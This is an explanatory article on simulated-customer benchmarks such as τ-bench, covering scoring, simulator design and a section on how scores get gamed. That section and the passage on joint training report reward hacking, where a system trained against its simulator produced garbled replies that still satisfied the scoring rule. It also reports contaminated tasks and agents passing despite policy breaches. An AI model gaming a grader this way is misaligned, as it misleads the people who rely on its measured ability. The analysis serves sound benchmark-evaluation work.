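# Simulated-user benchmarks for customer-service agents and their resistance to gaming

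## From fixed scripts to simulated customers

A customer-service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and acts on the company's records through tools, which are functions that look up an order, cancel a booking or issue a refund. It must also follow a policy, the company's written rules on matters such as which tickets a customer may change. Simulated-user benchmarks test such agents by having a second language model play the customer. The simulated customer replies to whatever the agent says, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The best-known benchmark of this kind is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024 and has extended twice since.

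Marking an agent's work is harder than marking an answer, because no single message in the conversation is the answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. A good agent says so, proposes cancelling and rebooking instead, waits for the customer's decision, and then makes the right entries in the database. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) made the same point about an older generation of systems, noting that one question and one reply rarely show whether the system solved the task.

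An agent can also send a good reply after making a mistake in the task itself. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a conversation in which an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its message to the customer was fine, and it had used the right tools in the right order. The error showed only in the database, where the loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Across the benchmark's sixteen systems, 650 conversations passed the check on the agent's reply but failed the full test, about a tenth of all conversations in which the reply counted towards the grade.

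### Recorded dialogues

For years, researchers usually tested such systems on stored conversations. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the largest collection of its day, with 10,438 dialogues written by 1,249 crowd workers. Some workers played tourists with a list of requests, such as a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights. Others played the clerk and searched a database for them. Annotators then labelled the purpose of each line.

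Researchers can use this material to measure whether a system keeps track of the tourist's requests and whether its next line resembles the clerk's. The test is cheap to run, and every system gets the same input. But the customer's lines are scripted, so they don't change in response to the system's replies.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, show how this goes wrong. In a stored dialogue, the clerk asks a tourist looking for Indian food about price, and the tourist answers, "Expensive would be great." A new system asks which part of town the tourist prefers, which is just as sensible, but it still receives the stored answer about price. The system must then continue a conversation that no longer makes sense, even though it made no mistake.

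To find out how much this mattered, Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model to play the tourist, then tested three existing systems with both the stored lines and the live simulator. With the simulator, MTTOD's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, UBAR's from 82.8% to 92.0%, and PPTOD's from 79.9% to 86.2%. UBAR also overtook MTTOD for first place. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, since the simulator had learned from the same dialogues as the systems and may have been easier to serve than a real customer. Still, changing only the customer raised scores by six to nine points, which is large when the three systems are within six points of each other.

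### The agenda-based simulator

Simulated customers that respond to an agent are older than language models. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) traces simulated evaluation back to the 1990s. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues published the most influential design, the agenda-based simulator, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007).

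Its simulated user has a state S = (A, G), an agenda and a goal. The goal G = (C, R) consists of constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda A is a stack of everything the user still has to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the program takes a random number of items, usually only a few, off the top of the stack and sends them as the user's move. Each item in the system's reply pushes a new item onto the stack. In the paper's worked example, the system misrecognises the request as one for a wine bar and asks about price. The program puts a correction on top of the stack and the answer about price underneath, so the user first repeats that the bar must serve beer and asks for "something cheap" a turn later.

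*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that this design is a probabilistic framework, although researchers often classify it as a rule-based simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand because they had no data, but one could also learn them from recorded conversations.

The hand-set version worked surprisingly well. The team used tens of thousands of simulated conversations to train a spoken tourist-information system, which earned 20 points for a success and lost one point for every turn. When 40 people then tried the system in 160 conversations, it recommended a correct venue in 145 of them (90.6%), despite a speech-recognition word error rate of 29.8%. Agenda-based simulators for MultiWOZ later became standard testing tools in dialogue competitions, according to *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue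 Systems* (2022).

Unlike stored dialogues, these simulators could therefore measure whether a system steers a conversation to its goal when the other side reacts. But the customers they could simulate were limited. The 2007 simulator and the system exchanged only symbols such as inform(area = central), so the simulator could not penalize confusing or rude wording. Someone also has to write the customer's goals as an agenda, which *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) judges infeasible for more complex tasks. For example, one τ-bench shopper wants to return one item and exchange two others, but if only one of these is possible, wants whichever saves more money. This is easy to write in English but awkward to represent as a stack. The 2019 paper also cites a warning from later work by Schatzmann and Young that better automatic scores did not guarantee better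 results with real users.

### Tests with people

The obvious alternative is to pay people to evaluate the system. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) distinguishes direct evaluation, where participants talk to the system and rate the experience, from indirect evaluation, where they read and rate finished transcripts. People can judge whether a reply was clear, whether the system wasted their time, and whether they would be willing to use it again. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) calls human evaluation the most reliable and most labour-intensive method.

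The labour required is an obstacle to testing agents with human participants. Yao and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent succeeds at the same retail task in all eight of eight attempts. With 115 retail tasks, that takes at least 920 conversations per model, compared with 160 in the whole 2007 study. Participants given the same task will also phrase it differently, lose patience at different points and disagree about what counts as good service, so part of any difference between two agents' results comes from having different customers.

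### The τ-bench family

τ-bench keeps the live customer and drops both the stack and the payroll. A task's author describes the customer in a paragraph of plain English, and a language model (GPT-4 in the original version) plays the part. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with an answer key, the changes that the author marked as correct. The first release had two domains, retail with 115 tasks and airline with 50.

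τ²-bench followed in June 2025. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools as well, namely the settings of a mock phone. The agent cannot switch off the customer's airplane mode and has to talk the customer through it, an arrangement the authors call dual control. They generated 2,285 telecom tasks by combining small faults and kept 114 for the benchmark.

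Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) added voice conversations, a banking domain, and corrections to the older tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, whose 97 tasks draw on 698 internal documents. The average task needs information from 18.6 of them. Some tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that never finds the right page cannot take the right action. Finding pages is only part of the difficulty, since the best score was just 39.7% even when agents were given the necessary documents directly.

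Two sources report how leading models do now. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and keeps live leaderboards, including *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an undated post from after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, gives an overview. The scores below are the share of tasks an agent solves on a single attempt.

| Domain | Score at launch | Leading scores since |
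|---|---|---|
| Retail | about 61%, GPT-4o, June 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | "routinely" above 80%, 2026 (Sierra) |
| Airline | about 35%, GPT-4o, June 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | "routinely" above 80%, 2026 (Sierra) |
| Telecom | 49%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, June 2025 (Barres and colleagues) | 99.1%, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 (Max), 23 November 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Banking | 25.5%, GPT-5.2, March 2026 (Shi and colleagues) | 37.4%, GPT-5.5, 2026 (Sierra); 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max, 1 December 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |

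Telecom no longer separates the best models. A score of 99.1% amounts to one failure in 114 tasks, and the third-placed model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 98.8%. Models still have room to improve on banking, where Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%) are just behind the leader. The three banking figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because scores in this domain depend on how the agent is allowed to search the documents. For its 2026 update, Sierra gave every model keyword search, search by meaning and a command line, and let it choose among them.

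Other groups have built tests on the same plan. ToolSandbox pairs a live simulated user with tools that change stored records. It grades the agent's steps as well as the final result, using "milestones" that the agent must reach and "minefields" that it must avoid. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) covers 25 domains, 14 of them combinations such as a flight plus a hotel. The best of the twelve models tested, Gemma4-31B-IT, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 61.3% of tasks and in all three on 41.1%. CRM-Agent-Bench, dated 2 December 2026, has 555 tasks in nine business domains. The sixteen systems tested scored between 64.3% and 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. Customer support was by far the hardest domain, with an average score of 56.4%.

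### Four routes to gaming

The leading telecom score doubled in seventeen months. Models improved a great deal over that time, and much of the rise is surely real, but the score alone doesn't show how much. Gaming means getting a higher score than the ability being measured justifies, whether through a developer's choices, training or the agent's own conduct. It can be unintentional, and it happens in four main ways.

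An agent can score well because it has already seen the tasks. Sierra publishes τ-bench's tasks with their answer keys, so they can end up in training data or in the agent's instructions. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, withdrew all results for one agent in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples included some from the test.

Weaknesses in the grader can also raise scores. A program that inspects the final database misses anything not recorded there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

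An agent can also benefit from the simulator's habits. Shi and colleagues note that many simulated users reveal what will happen later in the conversation and so act as "unwitting oracles". Training against one simulator makes the problem worse, because the agent learns whatever behaviour that simulator accepts. When Cheng and colleagues trained their simulator and MTTOD together, with success as the reward, the success rate rose from 91.0% to 97.1% while the fluency and coherence of the text declined. Asked for a restaurant's postcode and phone number, the trained system began its reply with "Cote is cb21uf". A person would have wondered what that meant, but the simulator carried on, and the reply satisfied the scoring rule because it contained the name and the postcode. A milder concern of the same kind applies to T1-Bench, where a Gemma model played the customer and a Gemma model came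 first. That may be coincidence, but the published results cannot rule out that the agent benefited from sharing a model family with the simulator.

Finally, the score depends on choices made by whoever reports it. The Princeton leaderboard lists OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, twice, once at 56% and once at 18%. Each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the surrounding program that feeds it messages and tools, and the scaffold probably explains the difference. Chance is an implausible explanation, because with 50 tasks and one run per entry the standard error is about seven points or less, and the gap is 38. The temptation to pick a flattering set-up grows with the attention a benchmark gets, and when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, τ²-bench's telecom domain was one of only ten tests behind Artificial Analysis' widely quoted index of model intelligence. According to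 gentic.news, OpenAI reported a telecom score of 98.0% at that launch, with the remark "no prompt tuning". The remark helps readers because instructions written around the telecom tasks could raise the score without any change to the model.

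## How one simulated conversation runs and is scored

Each τ-bench domain is a small mock company. The retail company has 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. GPT-4 wrote most of the code that generates these records, and Yao and colleagues fixed its bugs by hand. The agent can access the database only by calling tools, which are short Python functions (15 in retail and 13 in airline). About half of the tools change records, for instance by cancelling an order. The others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

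The agent also receives the policy, and the tools enforce some of its rules. For example, if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

The policy text matters more in the airline domain than in retail. When Yao and colleagues removed it from GPT-4o's prompt, the airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. They attribute this to retail's rules being simpler and closer to common sense. A good retail score is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent follows its policy rather than guessing what a shop would normally allow.

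The simulated customer's prompt contains the hidden instruction and the conversation so far, but nothing about the policy or the database.

| | Agent | Simulated customer | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | No | No |
| Hidden instruction | No | Yes | No |
| Database | Only through tools | No | Final state |
| Tool calls and their results | Yes | No | Only their effect on the database |
| Messages | Yes | Yes | The agent's messages |
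| Answer key | No | No | Yes |

The customer can't see tool results, so it depends on the agent for every fact about the company. In one conversation printed in the paper, a customer named Mei Kovacs wants to exchange a desk lamp for a less bright one. The agent lists two lamps as matching Kovacs's preferences, although the first is exactly as bright as the old one. The list gives each lamp's brightness, but Kovacs picks the first. Before making the exchange, the agent gives the details of the old and new lamps, both of medium brightness, and Kovacs confirms, so the task fails. Yao and colleagues list this kind of inattention as a limitation of the simulator, but argue that real customers do the same and that the agent has to cope with it.

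### A booking from start to finish

The paper also prints a complete successful conversation, with GPT-4o as the agent. The customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy and not before 11 a.m. Li prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and wants the lowest price. Li has three bags and does not want insurance. Li would like to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, Li wants to use the larger certificate and a particular credit card. Li is also instructed not to volunteer anything.

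Li starts by asking for a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for a user ID, then for the type of trip, the date, the cabin, the passengers and whether Li wants insurance. Li answers but doesn't mention the 11 a.m. limit, because the agent hasn't asked about times.

The agent now makes two tool calls, first to read Li's profile and then to search for direct flights. The policy forbids it to send a message and call a tool in the same step, so the customer waits while it works. The agent finds two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and offers both. Li only then mentions that they are too early. The agent searches for one-stop routes and finds four, two of which leave at 7 a.m. It offers the other two, at $255 and $261, and Li takes the cheaper one.

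Li then asks to pay with both certificates, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent explains this and proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card. Li agrees, the agent calls the booking tool and reports that the flight is booked, and Li ends the conversation. The agent took 11 of the 30 actions allowed. Seven were messages and four were tool calls, of which only the booking changed the database.

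The agent was a little lucky with the bags, because Li never mentioned having three. The agent saw that a gold member in economy may check three bags for free and put "3 free checked bags" in its summary of the booking, which Li confirmed. If the instruction had said one bag, the booking would have been wrong unless the simulated customer had noticed and objected.

The customer ends a conversation by sending a fixed stop marker instead of a reply. The simulator's prompt contains general rules for when to do this and how to talk, which other projects have borrowed. The adapted version in *LOGIGEN* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, instructs the model to write one line at a time, reveal only what the current step requires, and put the instruction into its own words. If the agent asks for an order number that isn't in the instruction, the customer should say that it doesn't remember.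 Models don't always follow this rule. When the agent in the lamp conversation asked for an email address, Kovacs invented one. The lookup failed and the agent asked for a name and zip code instead, so the invented address did no harm.

If a simulated customer ends the conversation right after saying "yes, please do that", the agent never gets the turn in which it would have made the change, and the grader finds an untouched database. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *τ^τ-Bench*, a benchmark in which a coding agent has to build the customer-service agent that simulated customers then test. Under their guidelines, the customer may stop only once the agent has confirmed that it has carried out every requested action or, if the customer only wanted information, has supplied all of it. The guidelines also provide separate markers for a transfer to another agent and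 for a situation that the instruction doesn't cover.

### The formal model

Yao and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can see only in part. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's action. The full definition has six components, (S, A, O, T, R, U):

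- The state S combines the contents of the database with the state of the customer, which consists of the hidden instruction and the conversation so far.
- The actions A are tool calls and messages to the customer.
- The observations O are what comes back, either a tool's result or the customer's reply.
- The transition function T determines how an action changes the state and what the agent observes next.
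- The reward function R gives the score.
- The instruction space U is the set of possible instructions.

The model is partially observable because the agent initially knows neither half of the state. It has to query the database to learn about the flights and question the customer to learn about the 11 a.m. limit. If a test gives the agent the whole request at the start, the agent no longer has to question the customer to learn the limit.

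The same tool call on the same database always produces the same new database and the same result. A message to the customer has a random outcome, because the program adds it to the conversation and then samples a reply from the language model that plays the customer. Temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, is set to 1.0 for the customer and 0.0 for the agent.

Because the database is deterministic, the actions in the answer key always lead to the same final records, which gives scoring an exact result to compare against. The replies are random, so rerunning a task produces a new conversation about the same problem. pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts, measures how consistently the agent handles this variation.

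### The reward

When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

**r = r_action × r_output**

Each factor is either 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key leads to. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the answer key requires. Some tasks, such as Mia Li's booking, require no particular information, so their result depends only on the database.

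The paper's worked example is Mei Davis, the shopper whose wishes were awkward to represent as a stack. Davis wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Under the instruction, the customer must mention both requests together. If only one is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief.

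Only one is possible, because the policy allows a single return or exchange per delivered order. The tools help enforce this limit. In another printed conversation, Yusuf Rossi asks to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The agent exchanges the keyboard first, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When it then tries to exchange the thermostat, the tool returns an error. Retail has no tool for undoing an exchange, so the agent can no longer pass.

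The agent therefore has to work out both savings before it changes anything. Returning the bottle saves its $54.04 price. For the exchange, the agent must look up every available pet bed and office chair, find the cheapest of each, and add up the differences from what Davis paid. The answer key's other amount is $41.64. Yao and colleagues don't show the calculation, but this must be the saving from the exchange, since Davis asks about no other option. The return saves $12.40 more, so Davis should choose it.

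The answer key therefore contains one database change, the return of the bottle from order W2890441 with the refund to Davis's credit card. It also requires the agent's messages to contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the 41.64 scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that gives both amounts but then exchanges the bed and the chair scores 0 × 1 = 0. The text check is literal, so "about $54" would not count.

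A literal check doesn't test whether the agent matched each amount to the right option. Suppose the agent swaps the amounts and tells Davis that the exchange saves $54.04. Its messages still contain both strings, so r_output is 1. But Davis wants to save as much as possible and should now choose the exchange. That leaves the database in the wrong state and makes r_action 0, so in this task the customer's reaction can expose a mistake that the text check misses.

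There is no partial credit. Another customer, Mei Patel, has mistyped an address, and the answer key contains four changes: a correction to Patel's profile, a correction to each of two orders, and a swap of one jigsaw puzzle for an easier one. GPT-4o made three of these changes correctly but scored 0 because it left the old address on the order without the jigsaw. It had seen that address when it looked up both orders, but Patel had asked it to correct only the order with the jigsaw. The authors count this as a failure by the agent to complete a compound request, which seems a little harsh given what Patel said.

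### Writing tasks with one right outcome

Comparing the final database with a single expected one is fair only if a faultless agent always produces that database. If an instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and the same faultless agent would pass once and fail once. τ-bench therefore words each instruction so that, together with the policy, it allows only one outcome.

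This is why the instructions are so detailed. Mia Li's cheapest one-stop route costs $204, but it leaves at 7 a.m., before her 11 a.m. limit. Two routes remain, and she prefers the cheaper one, at $255. The airline accepts only one certificate, so she uses the larger one, as she prefers. If any of these details were missing, two careful agents could make different bookings and both be right.

The policy and the records can also narrow the possible outcomes. Davis's instruction doesn't mention a refund method, but the policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. If Davis has no gift card, only one outcome is possible.

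Yao and colleagues could not easily foresee every ambiguity in an instruction, so they looked for them by trial and error. They wrote a first version, ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on it, read the conversation, and rewrote whatever had let the customer drift. They repeated this until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained. The runs also made the answer key easier to write, because they could copy the agent's actions and correct them instead of starting from scratch.

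They then ran GPT-4-turbo more than 40 times on each of the 115 retail tasks, for a total of more than 4,600 conversations, and checked every task with a success rate at or near zero. A task that a capable agent never solves may simply be difficult, but it may also have a wrong answer key or an instruction that leads the customer to a different outcome. Such tasks are much easier to identify with 40 runs than with one or two, since a single failure could be bad luck.

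Some mistakes in the instructions were harder to find. The benchmark's developers examined 40 failed GPT-4o conversations in retail and traced four to a typo or ambiguity in the instruction, which they then fixed. The agent caused the other 36 failures. In slightly more than half of these, it had entered a wrong detail in a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information.

The authors acknowledge that this process introduces "some element of implicit bias", because they tuned the customer's instructions with one particular agent, GPT-4-turbo. They could fill the gaps that its questions exposed, but a model that asks different questions may run into gaps that nobody has noticed and lose points for an ambiguity that isn't its fault.

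The launch results neither confirm nor rule out such an advantage. On retail tasks, three GPT-4 models took the top three places with scores of 56.5% to 61.2%, while Claude 3 Opus scored 44.2%. But on airline tasks, Opus scored 34.7%, ahead of GPT-4-turbo itself at 32.4%. The GPT-4 models may just have been better at retail. Separating the two explanations would require a second set of tasks tuned with a different company's model.

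Checking the tasks with low success rates reveals instructions that make a good agent fail, but it would miss tasks that a bad agent can pass, because those would have high success rates.

Barres and colleagues avoided much of this tuning in τ²-bench's telecom domain by building tasks from code. Each small fault comes with functions that create it, repair it and check the result. For example, one call turns airplane mode on and another turns it off. A program can combine several faults, apply all the repairs, and verify that the phone works only at the end. This shows, without running an agent, that the task can be solved. The method suits problems with a definite working state to restore, such as a broken data connection. A task based on Davis's wish to save as much money as possible would be harder to build this way.

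### Free wording, fixed result

When a task has only one right outcome, the grader can ignore almost everything about how the agent reached it. Mia Li's agent asked five questions in one message, but it would have received the same score if it had asked them one at a time, searched for one-stop flights first, or looked up the profile twice. The customer's phrasing can vary too, but in tests that use stored dialogues, an unexpected question can disrupt the test.

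The score is objective in the sense that two people who run the grader on the same conversation get the same result. Judging the conversation directly would be slower and less consistent. Yao and colleagues note that it often takes customers to judge whether the problem was solved and experts to judge whether the agent followed the rules. They say their method requires slow, careful work on each task but makes grading fast afterwards. People still use judgement when they write the answer key, and any mistake in it affects every agent that attempts the task.

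According to the paper, a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation. The grader never consults the policy, so a violation affects the score only if it changes the database or the required information. The grader would catch a refund to the wrong card, for example. But the retail policy also tells the agent to verify the customer's identity, to obtain an explicit yes before changing anything, and to give no subjective recommendations, and an agent could break all three rules without the final records showing it. Even Li's agent made a small mistake that the grader could not detect when it said that the limit of one certificate was "for safety reasons", a reason the policy gives for a different rule.

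"Might be" necessary is the right wording, because the claim depends on the single-outcome rule. If an instruction allows two reasonable results and the answer key lists only one, an agent can serve the customer well and still score 0.

Later benchmarks in the family have kept the two original checks, on the database and the required information, and added others. Barres and colleagues let a task's author choose among five criteria. Besides the two original checks, a task can test conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. It can also require particular actions to appear in the conversation, or check whether a plain-English statement is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Telecom tasks use only the final-state conditions.

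*τ^τ-Bench* still checks the database and the information given to the customer, but it also uses language models to judge whether the agent's messages follow certain rules. One judge reads only the opening words of each reply and fails an agent that uses the same template twice. "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repeat, while two replies that merely begin with "Thanks" do not. Comparing databases could not enforce this rule, but using a judge makes part of the score depend on a model's reading of the text, which the original grader was designed to avoid.

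## Design choices in building the simulated customer

Comparing databases works only if the simulated customer asks for what its instruction says and stops at the right moment. Language models don't do this reliably, so benchmark designers have to decide how tightly to control the model playing the customer. Tighter control prevents mistakes that would spoil a test but also removes some of the variety that makes a live simulation useful.

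### What the customer knows and when it says so

For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues divided the hidden instruction, originally a single paragraph, into fields: the reason for the call, the facts the customer knows, the facts it doesn't know, and directions for the conversation. One retail customer, Ivan Hernandez, has a user ID and an order number. Hernandez doesn't know whether the order has shipped or whether the shop allows partial cancellations, and doesn't remember an email address. Listing what the customer doesn't know gives the model a true answer when the agent asks, so it is less likely to invent an email address the way the lamp customer did.

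The instructions for the simulated customer Hernandez read almost like a flow chart. Hernandez first asks when the order will arrive and, if it hasn't shipped, asks to cancel the air purifier. If that is impossible, Hernandez asks to cancel the whole order, but cancels nothing if the refund can't go to a gift card. This leaves the model playing Hernandez little room to drift from the outcome in the answer key. However, the author has to foresee every branch, which plain-English instructions were supposed to make unnecessary. These instructions don't cover, for example, an agent offering to swap the purifier for a different one.

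The builders also decide when the customer reveals information. τ²-bench's general rules require every customer to wait until the agent asks for a piece of information, but models often break this rule. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had seven models take turns playing the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several pass-or-fail criteria for each task, based on the customer's instructions, and graded the customer against them. The most common fault was revealing information too early, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which the customer strayed from its goal. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number before the agent had asked for either.

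The agent's pass rate changed little when the customer disclosed something too early. It was 4 points lower on average, and higher in many comparisons, whereas it was 52 points lower when the customer strayed from its goal. But among the conversations that passed, the agent made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much, so it earned the same score for less work. The customer broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. That percentage is approximate, because one model both wrote and applied the criteria and a single author checked a small sample by hand.

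A stricter design makes disclosure depend on what the agent does. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies this to companion chatbots, with a simulated person who withholds something until the chatbot behaves in a way that prompts disclosure. Removing the information that controls disclosure changed the ranking of the chatbots by more than chance would explain, although no individual score changed detectably. A customer-service version could withhold an order number until the agent asks for it. The benchmark's designers would then have to define, for every fact, what counts as asking. The simulated customer would also volunteer less than some real customers, who open a call with their name and number.

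### Dual control

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer's environment determines much of what long instructions specify elsewhere. The customer has a mock phone, which is a small database of settings with 30 tools for using it. Half of the tools read information, such as the status bar, the state of the SIM card or the result of a speed test. The other half change something, for instance by turning airplane mode on or off, reseating the SIM card or restarting the phone. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. Neither side can use the other's tools, but their actions can interact. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the customer's line, the phone can connect abroad.

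Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralized POMDP, which extends the model used for τ-bench to two players. Each player has its own actions and observations, and only one acts at a time. The state of the world combines two databases:

**S_world = S_db,agent ⊗ S_db,user**

The reward depends on the shared result, so the agent can fail because of a phone setting that it cannot change directly.

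The customer's rules stop it from solving the problem alone, so it needs no plan of its own. It may use a tool only if the agent has asked for that action, and it must base its reply on what the tool returned. If the agent requests several actions at once, the customer must say it can do only one at a time.

The task generator builds each telecom problem from small faults. Each fault t has functions that create it (initialisation), repair it (solution) and check the result (assertion):

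**t = ({f_init}, {f_sol}, {f_assert})**

The faults fall into 15 groups, and faults in the same group either exclude each other or are alternatives. To build a task, a program picks at most one fault from each group and joins the function calls of the faults it picked.

One of the resulting tasks combines airplane mode with a loose SIM card. Initialisation switches airplane mode on and unseats the card, and the solution is to switch airplane mode off and reseat the card. The assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected", so an agent that stops after getting airplane mode switched off scores 0. In the printed conversation, the customer, John Smith, reports having no service. The agent asks for the connection status, and Smith finds airplane mode on. Smith turns it off at the agent's request, but the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card,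 which the phone doesn't recognise, and has Smith take it out and put it back. The signal returns and Smith ends the conversation.

Barres and colleagues kept 114 of 2,285 tasks, balancing the type of complaint and the number of faults. Of these, 29 are about missing service, 36 about mobile data and 49 about picture messages. Picture messages need mobile data, which in turn needs service, so the picture-message tasks can contain faults at all three levels. They take an average of 6.0 actions and up to 12, compared with an average of 2.3 for missing-service tasks.

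This design also lets researchers directly measure how much harder a task becomes when the agent has to work through a customer. In one version of the test, the agent received a written description of the problem and operated the phone itself. When the agent had to guide a customer instead, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower. These are 2025 models, and the best agents now solve nearly every telecom task with the customer present.

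In its announcement of τ²-bench, Sierra says that an agent must not only tell a customer to turn on data roaming but also make sure the customer can find the setting. The mock phone doesn't test whether the customer can find a setting, because it has no menus. When the agent told the simulated customer, Smith, to turn off airplane mode, Smith did so with one function call. Barres and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

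### Counting the customer's mistakes

Barres and colleagues audited 200 conversations by hand to find out whether tools make the simulator more reliable. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators checked each conversation for turns in which the customer broke the general rules or its own instructions, misused a tool, or said something unnatural or inconsistent. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible for the agent to complete, and benign otherwise.

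| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The caption of the original table states that telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself and the paper's text both give 6%.

In retail and airline, the simulated customers' most common error was breaking the rules on turn-taking and conversation flow, which rarely did any harm. Forgetting conditions in their instructions was more serious. One airline customer was told to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent reported that it was, the customer told the agent to look for other flights and ended the conversation. Customers also invented details such as a payment method. None of these errors occurred in telecom.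 In all eight telecom errors, the customer announced that it was being transferred to a human before the agent had made the transfer.

The drop in total errors, from 40% in retail to 16% in telecom, is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on critical errors is much weaker, because 3 in 50 and 6 in 50 could easily differ by chance. Barres and colleagues credit the tools and the tighter environment. But telecom customers also have less to remember, since a customer who wants a working phone doesn't have to weigh two refunds or three flight times. Testing these explanations separately would require giving tools to airline and retail customers, which the paper leaves to future work.

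Jain and Sandhu found that all seven of their simulators followed the customer's instructions least often in telecom. Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion in 47% of telecom conversations, compared with 91% in retail. Much of the difference from the earlier audit probably comes from what each study counted. Jain and Sandhu fail a customer for volunteering a phone number, which is not among the error types that Barres and colleagues list. The tools also don't always prevent the customer from making things up. In one conversation, a customer played by Gemma-26B said that it was turning airplane mode off but never called the tool. The phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent still passed.

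Other audits report lower error rates, though they measure different things. In the banking domain, Shi and colleagues found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps on a person's behalf, reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, or 1.3% per reply. If errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten customer replies would contain at least one.

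The simulated telecom customer makes fewer mistakes partly because its rules allow fewer behaviors. Real callers press the wrong button, try a fix that a friend suggested, or restart the phone without mentioning it. The simulated customer does none of these things, so an agent tested only with it may handle them badly. Loosening the rules would restore some of this variety, but it would also bring back errors such as the customer forgetting what it wanted.

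*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) shows how hard it is for a simulator to meet both goals in its title. It introduces UserLM-2.0, a model built to play users, and judges each simulated conversation on qualities that include conveying the whole request and sounding natural. When a request had six parts, 23.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid overall, and with seven parts, 12.6% were. Every earlier simulator in the comparison scored below 1% in both cases. The standard is strict, but customer-service requests with six or seven details are common, and Mia Li's flight booking had more.

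### Personas

A persona describes who the customer is, as opposed to what the customer wants. τ-bench's instructions often include a mood or manner. Mei Davis, for example, is sad and brief. τ²-bench separates the persona from the task and randomly assigns each telecom task an "easy" persona, a "hard" persona or none. The easy customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is patient, knows the basic settings and confirms each instruction. The hard customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing, interrupts with anxious questions and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren.

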